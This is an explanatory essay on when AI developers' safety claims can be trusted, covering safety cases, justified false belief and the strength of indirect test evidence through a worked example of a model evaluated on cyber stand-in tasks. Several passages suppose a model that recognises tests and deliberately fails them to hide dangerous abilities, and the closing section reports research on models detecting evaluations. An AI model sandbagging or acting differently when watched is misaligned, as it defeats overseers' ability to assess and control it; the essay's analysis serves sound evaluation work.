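# When Is It Reasonable to Trust an AI Developer's Safety Claims? Safety Cases, Indirect Evidence and Justified Belief

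## What is a safety claim, and when is the evidence for it indirect?

A safety claim is a statement that the risk from a system is acceptably low for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have long had to make such claims to regulators. AI developers now make them too, typically before they train a new model, use it in-house or release it to the public. Most attention goes to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, because a system that can do many kinds of skilled work may also help somebody attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon.

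Each part of the claim limits what the developer has promised. The system is a particular model with its safeguards, so the claim may no longer apply if the developer trains the model further or removes a filter. The use might be general office work but not medical diagnosis. The setting covers who can access the model and how. A model that is safe behind an online service, where staff can watch for misuse, may be unsafe once the developer publishes its weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), because anyone can then run it unobserved and train it for other purposes.

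"Acceptably low" also needs a definition. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give an illustrative limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. They expected early claims about AI to be much vaguer.

### Safety cases and where they come from

A developer who wants others to accept a safety claim has to give reasons, and a safety case is a way of setting them out. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard definition, published in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The argument has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Engineers also speak of assurance cases, which have the same form but can be about any property, such as security.

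Buhl and colleagues adapt this to AI and name four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In the scope, the developer specifies the system, its use and its setting. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, and the arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets them. The developer must start from the presumption that the system is unsafe and argue otherwise, so test results alone are not a safety case, and neither is a record that the developer followed its own rules. Several AI companies publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the precautions that apply above them. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

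*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, every plant needs a licence, and a standard condition of the licence requires a safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). Guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still lists that condition, along with others on documentation and periodic review.

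Disasters spread the idea to other industries. After an explosion killed 28 people at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and a chemical disaster followed at Seveso in Italy in 1976, British rules of 1984 required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own hazards. The Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 men in 1988, and the public inquiry led to safety case regulations for the offshore industry, which took effect in May 1993, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*. But safety cases can fail. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how a military aircraft's safety case missed the fire risk that later killed all 14 people aboard.

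Proposals to use safety cases for frontier AI became more common in 2024. Feakins and colleagues identify the paper by Buhl's group and another by Joshua Clymer and colleagues as the starting points. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have published templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills.

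Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, think the AI proposals leave out part of how engineers use safety cases. Aerospace engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until the aircraft leaves service, whereas the AI proposals mostly concern the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one step in showing that it is safe. The criticism is fair for much of the AI work, though Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers build the case during training and update it after release.

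Part of the difference lies in the technology. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a specification and can trace hazards through its parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train a large AI model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Much of what developers know about a model's dangers therefore comes from testing the finished model.

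### Model M

Suppose a developer has trained a model, M, and wants to offer it as a general assistant to anyone with an account on its online service. The company's staff worry that a customer with no security training could direct M to break into a firm's network and do serious damage. They cannot test this on a real firm, so security specialists write stand-in tasks, which take the place of the real harmful activity. The tasks include breaking into a practice server, finding the flaw in a piece of software, and moving unnoticed between machines on a closed network. M makes 300 attempts at such tasks and fails every time. The developer then announces that M cannot carry out a damaging cyber attack without expert help, and that it is safe to release in this respect.

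This is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely on such arguments at first and to stop relying on them as models became more capable. If a model passed the stand-in tasks, its developer would have to argue instead that safeguards stop the model from doing harm, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not cause serious harm.

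Lee and colleagues define the building blocks of a case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a file of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim in question. With the safety claim at the top, the case for Model M looks like this:

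```
CLAIM 1  Model M's cyber risk is acceptably low
         (general assistant, developer's online service).
 └─ ARGUMENT  A model that cannot carry out a damaging
              attack without expert help adds little risk.
     └─ CLAIM 2  M cannot carry out a damaging attack
                 without expert help.
         └─ ARGUMENT  Every such attack needs at least one
                      skill on a list. A model with none of
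                      them cannot carry one out.
             ├─ CLAIM 3  The list is complete.
             │   └─ ARGUMENT  New attacks will need skills
             │                that past attacks needed.
             │       └─ EVIDENCE  Specialists' review of
             │                    past attacks
             └─ CLAIM 4  M has none of the skills.
                 └─ ARGUMENT  A model with any of them would
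                              have completed a stand-in task.
                     └─ EVIDENCE  300 attempts, 300 failures
```

The Ministry of Defence's guidance in ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows developers to build such a tree by starting from the top claim and splitting it until evidence can support the pieces, or by starting from existing evidence and arranging it under a claim. A developer who starts from the evidence and already has 300 failures will be tempted to look for a claim that fits them.

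The argument lines are the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that puts the evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyber attack, with no argument between them. Without the lowest argument line in M's tree, the reader would go straight from "300 failures" to "has none of the skills", with no stated inference to question.

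### What has to be true for the 300 failures to count

Written out in full, the route from the test results to the developer's announcement runs through at least eight assumptions:

1. Each recorded failure was M's own failure, and no faulty test machine or marking script produced it.
2. A model able to use a skill against a real target would also manage it in the stand-in task.
3. The tasks cover every skill on the list, and the list covers every way of doing serious damage.
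4. The testers drew out the best that M can do, so that no customer with cleverer prompts, more time or better software tools will get much more from it.
5. M did not hold back, for instance because of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).
6. A success rate too low to show up in 300 attempts is also too low to matter once M has a great many users.
7. The model that customers use is the model that the testers examined, and stays so.
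8. The damage that experts could do with M's help is small, or the developer has dealt with it separately.

None of these appears in the announcement. The test included no experts, yet Claim 1 covers M's cyber risk as a whole, which includes the risk that M helps a skilled attacker work twice as fast. The developer can close this gap by narrowing the claim or by adding a branch to the tree. The 300 failures cannot close it, however carefully the developer's staff ran the tests.

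A developer can turn some assumptions into conditions on its safety case. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues allow in advance for the gains they would expect from a year of better prompting and supporting software, plus a margin for further training, and require a new safety case once a model's gains exceed that allowance. Other assumptions need their own evidence, such as a trial in which outside specialists try to draw more capability out of M than the developer's testers did. If any of the eight assumptions turned out to be false, it could be a defeater, a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for the claim. A developer might have good grounds for all eight and still be wrong about one.

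### Direct measurement and indirect evidence

Indirect evidence supports a claim only through a further assumption that links the observation to the claim. The 300 failures are indirect evidence for Claim 2 because the testers watched M attempt practice exercises, and the claim is about real attacks.

By contrast, a driver can check the claim that a lorry weighs less than ten tonnes by parking it on a weighbridge and reading the figure. The driver still has to assume that the weighbridge is accurate, but it measures the very property the claim is about, and an inspector can test its accuracy by loading a known weight. Nobody can test the stand-in tasks in the same way, because that would require a model that has carried out damaging attacks in the world.

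The same observation can be direct evidence for one claim and indirect evidence for another. The test log directly establishes that M failed those tasks, under those conditions, on those days, but it is only indirect evidence for a claim about what M *cannot* do, for any customer, with any prompt, on a real network.

Developers can rarely measure risk directly before release. If a catastrophe has a one in ten million chance of happening each year, an operator would expect to wait ten million years to see one. Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases may target proxies such as capability thresholds, but want developers to move towards measuring risk itself as methods improve. Lee and colleagues see a related problem in the lack of an agreed right answer to test AI systems against. Developers instead rely on showing that a system is no worse than what it replaces, or on substitutes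 such as expert consensus and simulated games.

Six kinds of evidence make up most of what developers offer, and each needs its own link to the safety claim.

| Kind of evidence | What the developer observes | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether the model completes tasks that need a dangerous skill | The tasks resemble the real activity, and the model showed its full ability |
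| Behavioural tests | What the model does in staged situations where it could misbehave | It behaves the same way outside the test |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failure) | Whether hired attackers get past the safeguards | Real attackers are no more skilled, patient or numerous |
| Analysis of model internals | Patterns in the model's inner computations | Researchers interpret the patterns correctly |
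| Deployment records | Incidents and misuse during actual use | Staff would notice harm, and future use will resemble past use |
| Facts about the development process | Training data, reviews, decisions about safeguards | Work of this kind does tend to produce safe systems |

Deployment records are the closest to a direct measurement because they cover the real system in real use. But none exist at a first release, and they may show no sign of a rare catastrophe until it happens. Analysis of internals examines the mechanism itself, but when Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, even the developers lacked a mechanistic understanding of their models. Aviation relies heavily on process facts, where long experience connects ways of working with accident rates. AI developers have far less of that experience.

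### Who can see what

Three parties have a stake in Claim 1. The developer writes the safety case. An assessor from outside the developer's team examines it. The assessor may be an auditor, a government institute or a regulator, and a regulator may also decide whether the release goes ahead. An outsider, such as a customer, a journalist or the firm whose network M might attack, is affected by the decision.

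The developer sees more of the evidence than anyone else. Wilkinson observes that the operator of an oil platform or chemical plant will always know it better than any regulator. Buhl and colleagues say much the same of AI developers, adding that some of what they know is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. M's developer has the record of all 300 attempts, the tasks that the specialists wrote and then dropped, the prompts they tried first, and the training data. But the developer can be mistaken about all of this, and it has a financial interest in selling its product.

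An assessor sees the safety case and whatever else the developer shares or a regulator can compel it to share. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers check how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim and rerun some of the tests. An assessor with access to the model, M, could also try better prompts and inspect the marking script. An assessor who has only the safety case can judge whether its argument is coherent, but has little way to tell whether the underlying test log is complete.

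The outsider has only the announcement and perhaps a published summary, since developers may keep parts of a safety case secret and the rest can be long and technical. A numerate outsider can work out from "300 attempts, 300 failures" roughly how high the true success rate on those particular tasks could plausibly be. The outsider has to take the developer's or an assessor's word for the other assumptions.

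## Can a belief in a safety claim be justified and still false?

Most philosophers would say yes, because a person can have good grounds for believing something that turns out to be false. The staff who tested Model M may be in that position. A minority say no, because they think a false belief can at best be excusable. The disagreement matters after an accident, when a developer has to explain why it told the public that its system was safe.

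### Truth, justification and knowledge

Whether a claim is true depends on how things are, not on what anyone can show. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a tossed coin that nobody checks, which may have landed heads even if nobody can ever tell. Likewise, M either can or cannot carry out a damaging attack without expert help, and the 300 failures don't affect which is true.

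Whether a belief is justified depends on the believer's grounds for it. If William feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true but unjustified, and we would not say that he knew. Knowledge seems to need both truth and justification, so the traditional analysis holds that a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

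*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that that analysis is too simple. Gettier assumes without argument that a person can be justified in believing something false. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he had strong evidence for it, but he did not know it. Philosophers now call any belief that is justified but true only by luck a "Gettier case".

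A simpler example comes from Bertrand Russell, and Rushby (2020) brings it into safety engineering in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Rushby describes this as bad luck followed by good luck. The clock has stopped, so Alice could easily have been wrong, but the time happens to match.

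A justified false belief has the bad luck without the good. If Alice had looked at the same clock at twenty past four, she would have had the same grounds and a false belief. Claim 2 in M's safety case, that M cannot carry out a damaging attack without expert help, could go the same ways:

| What happened | Is Claim 2 true? | Status of the developer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tested carefully, and M failed because it lacks the skills | Yes | Justified, and knowledge on the usual account |
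| Staff tested carefully, but M hid its skills and left no sign of it | No | Justified but false, on the majority view |
| An overnight update broke a reliable marking script, which then recorded every attempt as a failure. M lacks the skills anyway | Yes | A Gettier case: justified, but true by luck |
| Nobody tested M, and the managing director had a good feeling about it | Yes | True, with no justification |

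The case in the second row is the one that hurts people. In the third, nobody is harmed and nobody discovers that the script is broken, so the developer will probably use it again on its next model. A run of releases without an incident may contain several cases like this, which is one reason why a clean record is weaker evidence about a developer's methods than it seems.

Rushby gives little weight to Gettier cases, since engineers have no interest in poorly justified beliefs that turn out to be true. He thinks Alice's justification is at fault, and that a reviewer would criticise her for not considering whether the clock was working. This seems harsh for everyday life, where people read clocks without checking them, but a safety case has to meet a higher standard. By that standard, the marking script in the third row is also a failure of justification if nobody checked it after the update.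 Rushby says that only the omniscient have access to truth, and that the best people can have is well-justified belief. His demanding test for such belief is that nobody should be able to imagine new information that would overturn the case.

### Kaas and Habli's argument

A developer who publishes a safety claim seems to be claiming knowledge. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) work out in four steps what kind of knowledge it could be. Their running example is an AI system that predicts when an intensive care patient can safely come off a ventilator.

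Kaas and Habli start by arguing that safety claims are descriptive, meaning that they state how things are and make no recommendation. This is not obvious, because saying "the lift is safe" usually invites people to get in. Suppose a lift's cables can hold a hundred times any load it will carry. Someone who insists on a thousand times is disputing values, but once people agree on a standard, whether the cables meet it is a question of fact. In M's case, the value judgement went into deciding what counts as "acceptably low" risk. Kaas and Habli admit that facts and values are hard to separate in practice, because people with different values may disagree about whether the same evidence is enough. Someone who runs a hospital network might want more than 300 attempts. Still, their argument needs only the conceptual separation, since a claim about how things are can be false.

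Next, they argue that a developer with a proper safety case claims to know that the system is safe, rather than just reporting an opinion. Because of Gettier's cases, they add to justified true belief the condition that the justification must come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Their example of such a process is reading and understanding the results of safety tests.

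The third step is that a safety case is an informal argument, in ordinary language, whose inferences usually allow exceptions. The ventilator system, for example, may be safe in a hospital that has trained its staff to use it and unsafe in one that has not. In a formal proof, true premises and correct inferences guarantee the conclusion, but the conclusion of a safety case can be false even when the argument for it is good. Kaas and Habli call such a conclusion a fallible knowledge claim.

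Finally, they argue that no form of argument could make it certain that an AI system is safe. One familiar reason is that developers neither fully specify nor fully understand what a trained model does. Kaas and Habli add that different organisations can use the same general-purpose system in very different ways, and that its effects can spread across the world.

The conclusion is right, but the third step supports it less well than Kaas and Habli suggest. As they say themselves, a formal proof is only as certain as its premises, and the premises of a safety case are about the world. The developer could turn M's case into a valid deduction: any model with a listed skill would have completed a stand-in task, M completed none, so M has no listed skill. That would not convince anyone who doubts the first premise. Rushby requires the reasoning steps of a safety case to be deductive and confines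 all the uncertainty to the evidence at the bottom, but his conclusions are still only plausible, not certain. He disagrees with Kaas and Habli about which part of a safety case should contain the uncertainty, but neither approach can remove it.

Kaas and Habli call safety claims fallible knowledge claims because they can turn out to be false, but on the standard view nobody can know something false. Many people were sure that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election, and some might say that they "knew" it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) treat such talk as exaggeration, though at least one, Allan Hazlett, takes it literally. If M could carry out an attack all along, then its developer never knew that it could not, and its claim to know this was mistaken.

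This is consistent with fallibilism, understood as the view that people can know things on grounds that do not guarantee them. Kaas and Habli describe it as combining two strong intuitions, that people make mistakes and that they nevertheless know quite a lot. A developer whose model lacks the skills may know this from careful tests, even though a model that hid its skills could have produced the same results. After an accident, however, the developer cannot say that it had fallible knowledge that M was safe. It can say that it had good reason to think it knew, if that is true.

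### Reliable processes

The demand for a reliable process comes from process reliabilism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The New Evil Demon Problem*, Alvin Goldman's 1979 version holds that a belief is justified if the processes that produced it are reliable in the kind of environment where the person formed it, and if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them not to hold the belief.

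If a method gives the right answer 95 times in 100, the five false beliefs it produces are as justified as the rest. So reliabilists can accept justified false beliefs. They can also accept justified beliefs that are true by luck, such as Alice's, because she read a clock and that is a reliable way to learn the time. Kaas and Habli claim only that the reliability condition mitigates the problem of luck, and even that may overstate its effect. Rushby objects that a similar, earlier proposal by Frank Ramsey shifts the problem to defining a reliable process.

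Now suppose that M recognised the stand-in tasks as tests and hid its ability by failing them on purpose. On Goldman's account, whether the developer's belief was justified depends on facts the developer may have no way of knowing. If very few models of M's kind hide their abilities, testing them with stand-in tasks is a reliable method, and the developer's belief was justified but false. If most models as capable as M hide their abilities, the method is unreliable and the belief was unjustified, however carefully the staff worked.

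It also depends on how one describes the method. "Testing software before release" has a long record of success. "Testing a language model with practice hacking tasks" has a much shorter one, and "inferring that a model lacks an ability because it failed tests it could recognise as tests" may have no successes. All three describe what M's developer did. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is a practical difficulty for safety claims because a developer will naturally choose the description with the best record.

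The second part of Goldman's condition is easier to apply, because an assessor can ask what else the developer could have tried without knowing how many models hide their abilities. Perhaps the developer could have trained M further on the stand-in tasks to see whether its scores jumped suspiciously fast, or given it to outside specialists for a month. If a reliable check like these was available and would have changed the developer's mind, the belief was unjustified on Goldman's account, even if the original tests were generally reliable.

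### The deceived believer

In the early 1980s, Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer used Descartes's idea of a demon that feeds a person false experiences to raise an objection to reliabilism that philosophers still argue about. Graham gives a modern version in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her exact psychological double, floats in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences. Nearly everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, and she cannot find this out. Yet she seems to respond to her experiences as sensibly as Norma does.

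If so, Vicki's beliefs are as justified as Norma's, even though the process that produces Vicki's is wholly unreliable. Then a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process, which contradicts reliabilism.

The same thought experiment works for safety cases. Suppose two developers have identical files: the same tasks, the same precautions, the same 300 failures and the same notes on what might have gone wrong. One developer's model lacks the skills, while the other's is M, which hid them. A regulator could not justify approving the first release and refusing the second. At the time of the decision, the two developers seem equally entitled to their belief.

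Some reliabilists give what Graham calls the heroic response and deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. On this view, a belief is justified only if it is formed in a way that tends to produce true beliefs. Vicki's beliefs are not formed that way, although she is perfectly rational. Similarly, M's developer would have been rational in believing Claim 2, but not justified.

Goldman tried to avoid this result. In 1986, he suggested that a process needs to be reliable only in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Vicki's vat is not normal, so her perception still counts as reliable. But as John Pollock and Joseph Cruz pointed out, the theory puts no limit on how people came by their general beliefs. In AI safety, a developer who had always assumed that models try their best in tests could dismiss a hidden ability as abnormal, and its complacency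 would then help justify its safety claim. Goldman gave up the idea two years later, for other reasons.

He then distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if the process that produced it is reliable in the circumstances, and weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. The developer with the harmless model could have strong justification, while M's developer could have only weak justification. Laurence BonJour objected that the deceived person seemed *as* justified as everyone else, yet the distinction gives her an inferior kind of justification. For safety, the more worrying problem is that blamelessness requires little. Someone who has been brainwashed may be blameless for what they believe, so a regulator should want more than blamelessness from a developer.

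The thought experiment also has a limit. We sympathize with Vicki because she has no way of discovering the deception, but M's developer usually has ways to look for it. It can examine M's internal workings, retrain it, or look for odd differences between its performance on dangerous tasks and on harmless ones that need similar skills. So the demon argument protects a developer only if M's deception would have survived every check the developer could reasonably have made, and it doesn't protect a developer that made no such checks.

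### Excused but not justified

A more radical response to Vicki is that no false belief is ever justified. Littlejohn defends this view in *Justification and the Truth-Connection*, though he acknowledges that it is unorthodox. He holds that a person's reasons justify a belief only if they show that the person is right. Graham notes that Littlejohn and Timothy Williamson have since gone further and argued that only beliefs amounting to knowledge are justified.

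Littlejohn's case rests on J. L. Austin's distinction between justifying and excusing. People accused of doing something wrong can argue that they had sufficient reason to do it, which is a justification. Or they can admit that they lacked sufficient reason but argue that it would be unfair to blame them, which is an excuse. In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn grants that everyone reacts positively to the deceived believer. But he thinks we would expect the same reaction if she had a good excuse, so it cannot show that her belief was justified.

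If a surgeon does everything right and the patient still dies, we regret the death but don't think worse of the surgeon. Littlejohn makes a similar distinction between a person and their belief. We can defend the person by showing that they formed their beliefs responsibly, but to defend the belief we must show that it met the standards for belief, and he thinks one of those standards is truth. On his account, if M hid its ability and the staff did everything that anyone could reasonably expect, then the staff deserve no blame, but their belief in Claim 2 was never justified.

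Not all of the arguments for this position are secure. Williamson holds that the primary standard for belief is knowledge. He also describes a weaker "tertiary" standard, which a person meets, roughly, by believing what someone disposed to meet the primary standard would believe in the same situation. He argues that meeting only the weaker standard excuses a belief without justifying it, and gives examples of beliefs that he thinks meet it but that seem plainly unjustified. Dykstra replies in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* that these beliefs don't meet the standard when it is stated carefully. If so, Williamson would need another reason to think that meeting it is not enough for justification.

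The strict view has some appeal for safety claims. If M wrecks a firm's network, the firm is unlikely to be impressed by a developer that calls its belief justified. Saying "We were wrong, and here is why you should not blame us" sounds more honest, and it concedes from the start that something needs putting right. But the strict standard doesn't help before a release, when people can assess only the grounds for a claim. Littlejohn accepts that people cannot tell that a belief they currently hold is justified but falls short of knowledge, and a regulator can check whether Claim 2 is true only by looking at the evidence for it.

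This is why engineers use "justified" in the majority's sense. Rushby describes well-justified belief as the best available approach to truth, and Kaas and Habli say outright that a justified belief in a system's safety may turn out to be false. Someone who agrees with Littlejohn can read "reasonable" wherever an engineer writes "justified", and will rarely disagree with the engineer unless the system turns out to be unsafe.

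### Ten types of aircraft

False beliefs are also a matter of arithmetic. Rushby considers engineers who are 90 percent confident that an aircraft's software is free of faults. If they approve ten types of aircraft with that level of confidence, they should expect one of the ten to have faulty software. Assuming that the ten are independent, the chance that at least one is faulty is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

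or 65 percent. A fault need not cause an accident, because software fails only when it meets conditions that trigger the fault, and Rushby also relies on a record of flights without failure before he calls the overall assurance adequate. But the belief that all ten types are free of faults is more likely to be false than true, though the engineers had the same good grounds for each one.

Rushby also suggests a more concrete reading of the 90 percent figure, as meaning that if ten systems passed the same evaluation, at most one of them would ever suffer a critical failure. Taken literally, this is too strong, because one in ten is an average. If each system has a one in ten chance of such a failure, there is about a 26 percent chance that two or more of the ten will have one.

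Raising the confidence threshold helps, up to a point. At 99 percent confidence, the chance of at least one false claim among ten falls to about 10 percent, but among a hundred claims it is 63 percent. Any threshold short of certainty will let through some false claims if people apply it often enough, and Kaas and Habli give good reasons to think that certainty about AI systems is unavailable. A regulator who approves a hundred claims can therefore have good grounds for accepting each of them and for thinking that at least one is false. Authors are in the same position when they stand by every sentence in a book but apologise in the preface for the mistakes that must remain.

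The arithmetic also gives outsiders a rough way to check a developer's confidence. Suppose a developer makes ten safety claims, each with 90 percent confidence, and one proves false. That is the expected number, so it isn't evidence that the developer was careless. Three or more false claims would give outsiders reason to doubt the developer's confidence, because that would happen only about 7 percent of the time if the 90 percent figure were accurate and the claims were independent.

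Independence is a less plausible assumption for AI than for the ten aircraft. Suppose ten developers all rely on the assumption that their models cannot tell a test from real use, and that this assumption has a 90 percent chance of being true. If it's false, all ten are wrong about their models. The expected number of false claims is still one, but there is a 90 percent chance of none and a 10 percent chance of ten. Nine years without trouble would be quite likely, and would do little to prepare anyone for a year in which all ten claims were false.

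### Three ways to be wrong

When a safety belief proves false, the cause may be bad luck, an overlooked defeater or careless reasoning, and the developer's position differs in each case. Rushby names only two ways a safety case can be flawed. Either the evidence is too weak, or something in the argument is wrong or missing. But reasonable people and negligent ones can produce the same flaw, and Kaas and Habli mention that researchers have found fallacious reasoning in actual safety cases. So it helps to ask what the people involved did.

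In a case of bad luck, M's developer did sound work: it looked for evidence on each of the eight assumptions, recorded the doubts that remained, and set a sensible threshold. Perhaps M completes such tasks once in every hundred attempts on average, and none of the 300 attempts succeeded, which would happen about 5 percent of the time. The belief was then justified on the majority view and excusable on Littlejohn's. The developer has to withdraw the claim and deal with the harm, but one such failure is a poor reason to abandon the method.

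An overlooked defeater is one that nobody thought of. If none of the staff ever asked whether M could recognise a test, the justification for their belief depends on whether a competent team would have asked, and that changes over time. When nobody in the field has raised a possibility, missing it looks a lot like bad luck. Once the possibility is well known, missing it is a failure to do the job, even if the team is using methods that were acceptable a few years earlier. Similarly, Alice's trust in the clock was excusable until a colleague told her that it keeps stopping.

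Careless reasoning is different because the staff had the evidence they needed but drew a conclusion it didn't support. They may have noticed that the practice server crashed during forty of the attempts and still counted those as M's failures. Or they may have gone from "M failed our tasks" to "M's cyber risk is acceptably low" without considering what a skilled attacker could do with its help. Their belief would be unjustified and inexcusable even if it were true. The developer's announcement would be the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, an investigator would need records from before the release that show which objections the staff considered and what they did about them.

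## How much does indirect evidence say about the claim?

A test result supports a claim only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. M's 300 failures are strong evidence that it lacks hacking skills if a model with those skills would almost certainly have completed at least one of the tasks. If a skilled model would probably have failed them all too, even 300 failures are weak evidence.

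Lee and colleagues observe that safety arguments about AI depend more on induction and statistical inference than traditional ones do. An inductive argument can be weak or strong, so it helps to have a measure of strength. The usual one is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

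An assessor updates on a test result by multiplying the odds of the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 10 raises the odds tenfold, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Developers can usually estimate the first probability, since a harmless model would fail hacking tasks. The second is harder to estimate because it depends on how a dangerous model would behave, and the developer may never have built one.

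### A clean result for Model M

Suppose an assessor gives M a 10 percent chance of having the ability before seeing any results. The odds that M lacks it are then 9 to 1. The 300 attempts count as a single test, and the result is "clean" if M completes none of them. A model without the ability always gets a clean result. A model that has the ability and tries its best completes at least one attempt 90 percent of the time, so it gets a clean result 10 percent of the time.

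The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, and the odds improve to 90 to 1. The probability that M has the ability falls to about 1.1 percent:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.011$$

This assumes that M would try. Suppose instead that an able M would have an even chance of holding back throughout the test. A model that holds back always gets a clean result, so the probability of a clean result from an able M rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.

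| If M has the ability, it holds back | Chance of a clean result from an able M | Likelihood ratio | Chance that M has the ability, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 10% | 10 | 1.1% |
| with a 50% chance | 55% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| always | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The testers did the same work in all three rows and ended up with the same log.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the 10 percent starting figure. An assessor who started at 40 percent, perhaps because similar models already have the ability, would agree on how strong the evidence is but end up at 27 percent in the middle row. So two people can find no fault with the same safety case and still disagree about whether to release M.

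Running more tests can lower the probability in the middle row, but only if the misses are random. If they are, and M always tries its best, a second clean result brings the probability down to about 0.1 percent. If the tests miss M's ability because none of the tasks calls for the one skill it has, they will miss it again.

If M always holds back, repeating the test provides no further evidence, because each clean result has a ratio of 1. In the middle row, a second clean result lowers the probability from 5.8 to 5.3 percent, and a thousand more would leave it at 5.3, because almost all of the remaining probability is for a version of M that can pass any number of such tests. Repetition would help more if M decided separately each time whether to hold back, but a model that hides its ability because it recognises a test has the same reason to hide it when the test is repeated.

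### Four gaps between the result and the claim

A dangerous model can also get a clean result without holding back. As the assumptions behind M's announcement implied, the stand-in tasks may differ from the real harm, the testers may not draw out the model's full ability, and the model may act differently once people use it for real work. Even good behaviour in real use may not reveal the model's disposition, meaning what it would do given a motive and an opportunity. Each gap raises the bottom of the fraction and so weakens the evidence.

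Tests of biological knowledge show how a stand-in task can differ from the harm it is used to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the tests and safeguards for its newest model, describes four tests of whether the model could help a novice make a known biological threat. All four use written questions about laboratory work, because OpenAI hypothesises that practical lab skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. On 322 virology questions, Astra gave fully correct answers 56 percent of the time, while 36 virologists averaged 22 percent. On 108 questions about repairing faulty lab protocols, it scored 41 percent, below the 54 percent that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert.

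On one stand-in test, Astra appears far better than the experts, and on the other it appears worse. Neither test involves a novice in a laboratory. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology, and it says that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. For M, the worrying error would be the opposite, a model that fails the practice tasks but succeeds on a real network, and nobody can safely check how often that happens.

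The gap between weak prompting and full ability is easier to measure, at least in part. On another of OpenAI's tests, with 60 questions about practical know-how, Astra scored 63 percent, below the expert benchmark of 80. But Astra refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between those scores, and how OpenAI counts refusals determines whether the model scores above or below the benchmark.

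Testers can see when a model refuses, but they may not know that a better prompt exists. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, and found that questions that drew out this ability in one model could give near-chance results on others. If M's testers reused prompts that worked on an earlier model, their tests might reveal the ability, if M has it, only 60 percent of the time instead of 90. A clean result would then leave a 4.3 percent chance that M has the ability, even if it never held back. OpenAI says its own capability tests give a lower bound, and that further training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out more.

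### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness has become the most closely studied part of the gap between test and deployment. Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They gave the records to different models and asked questions such as whether the conversation was part of an evaluation, choosing the questions separately for each model to get its best performance.

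The twelve models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

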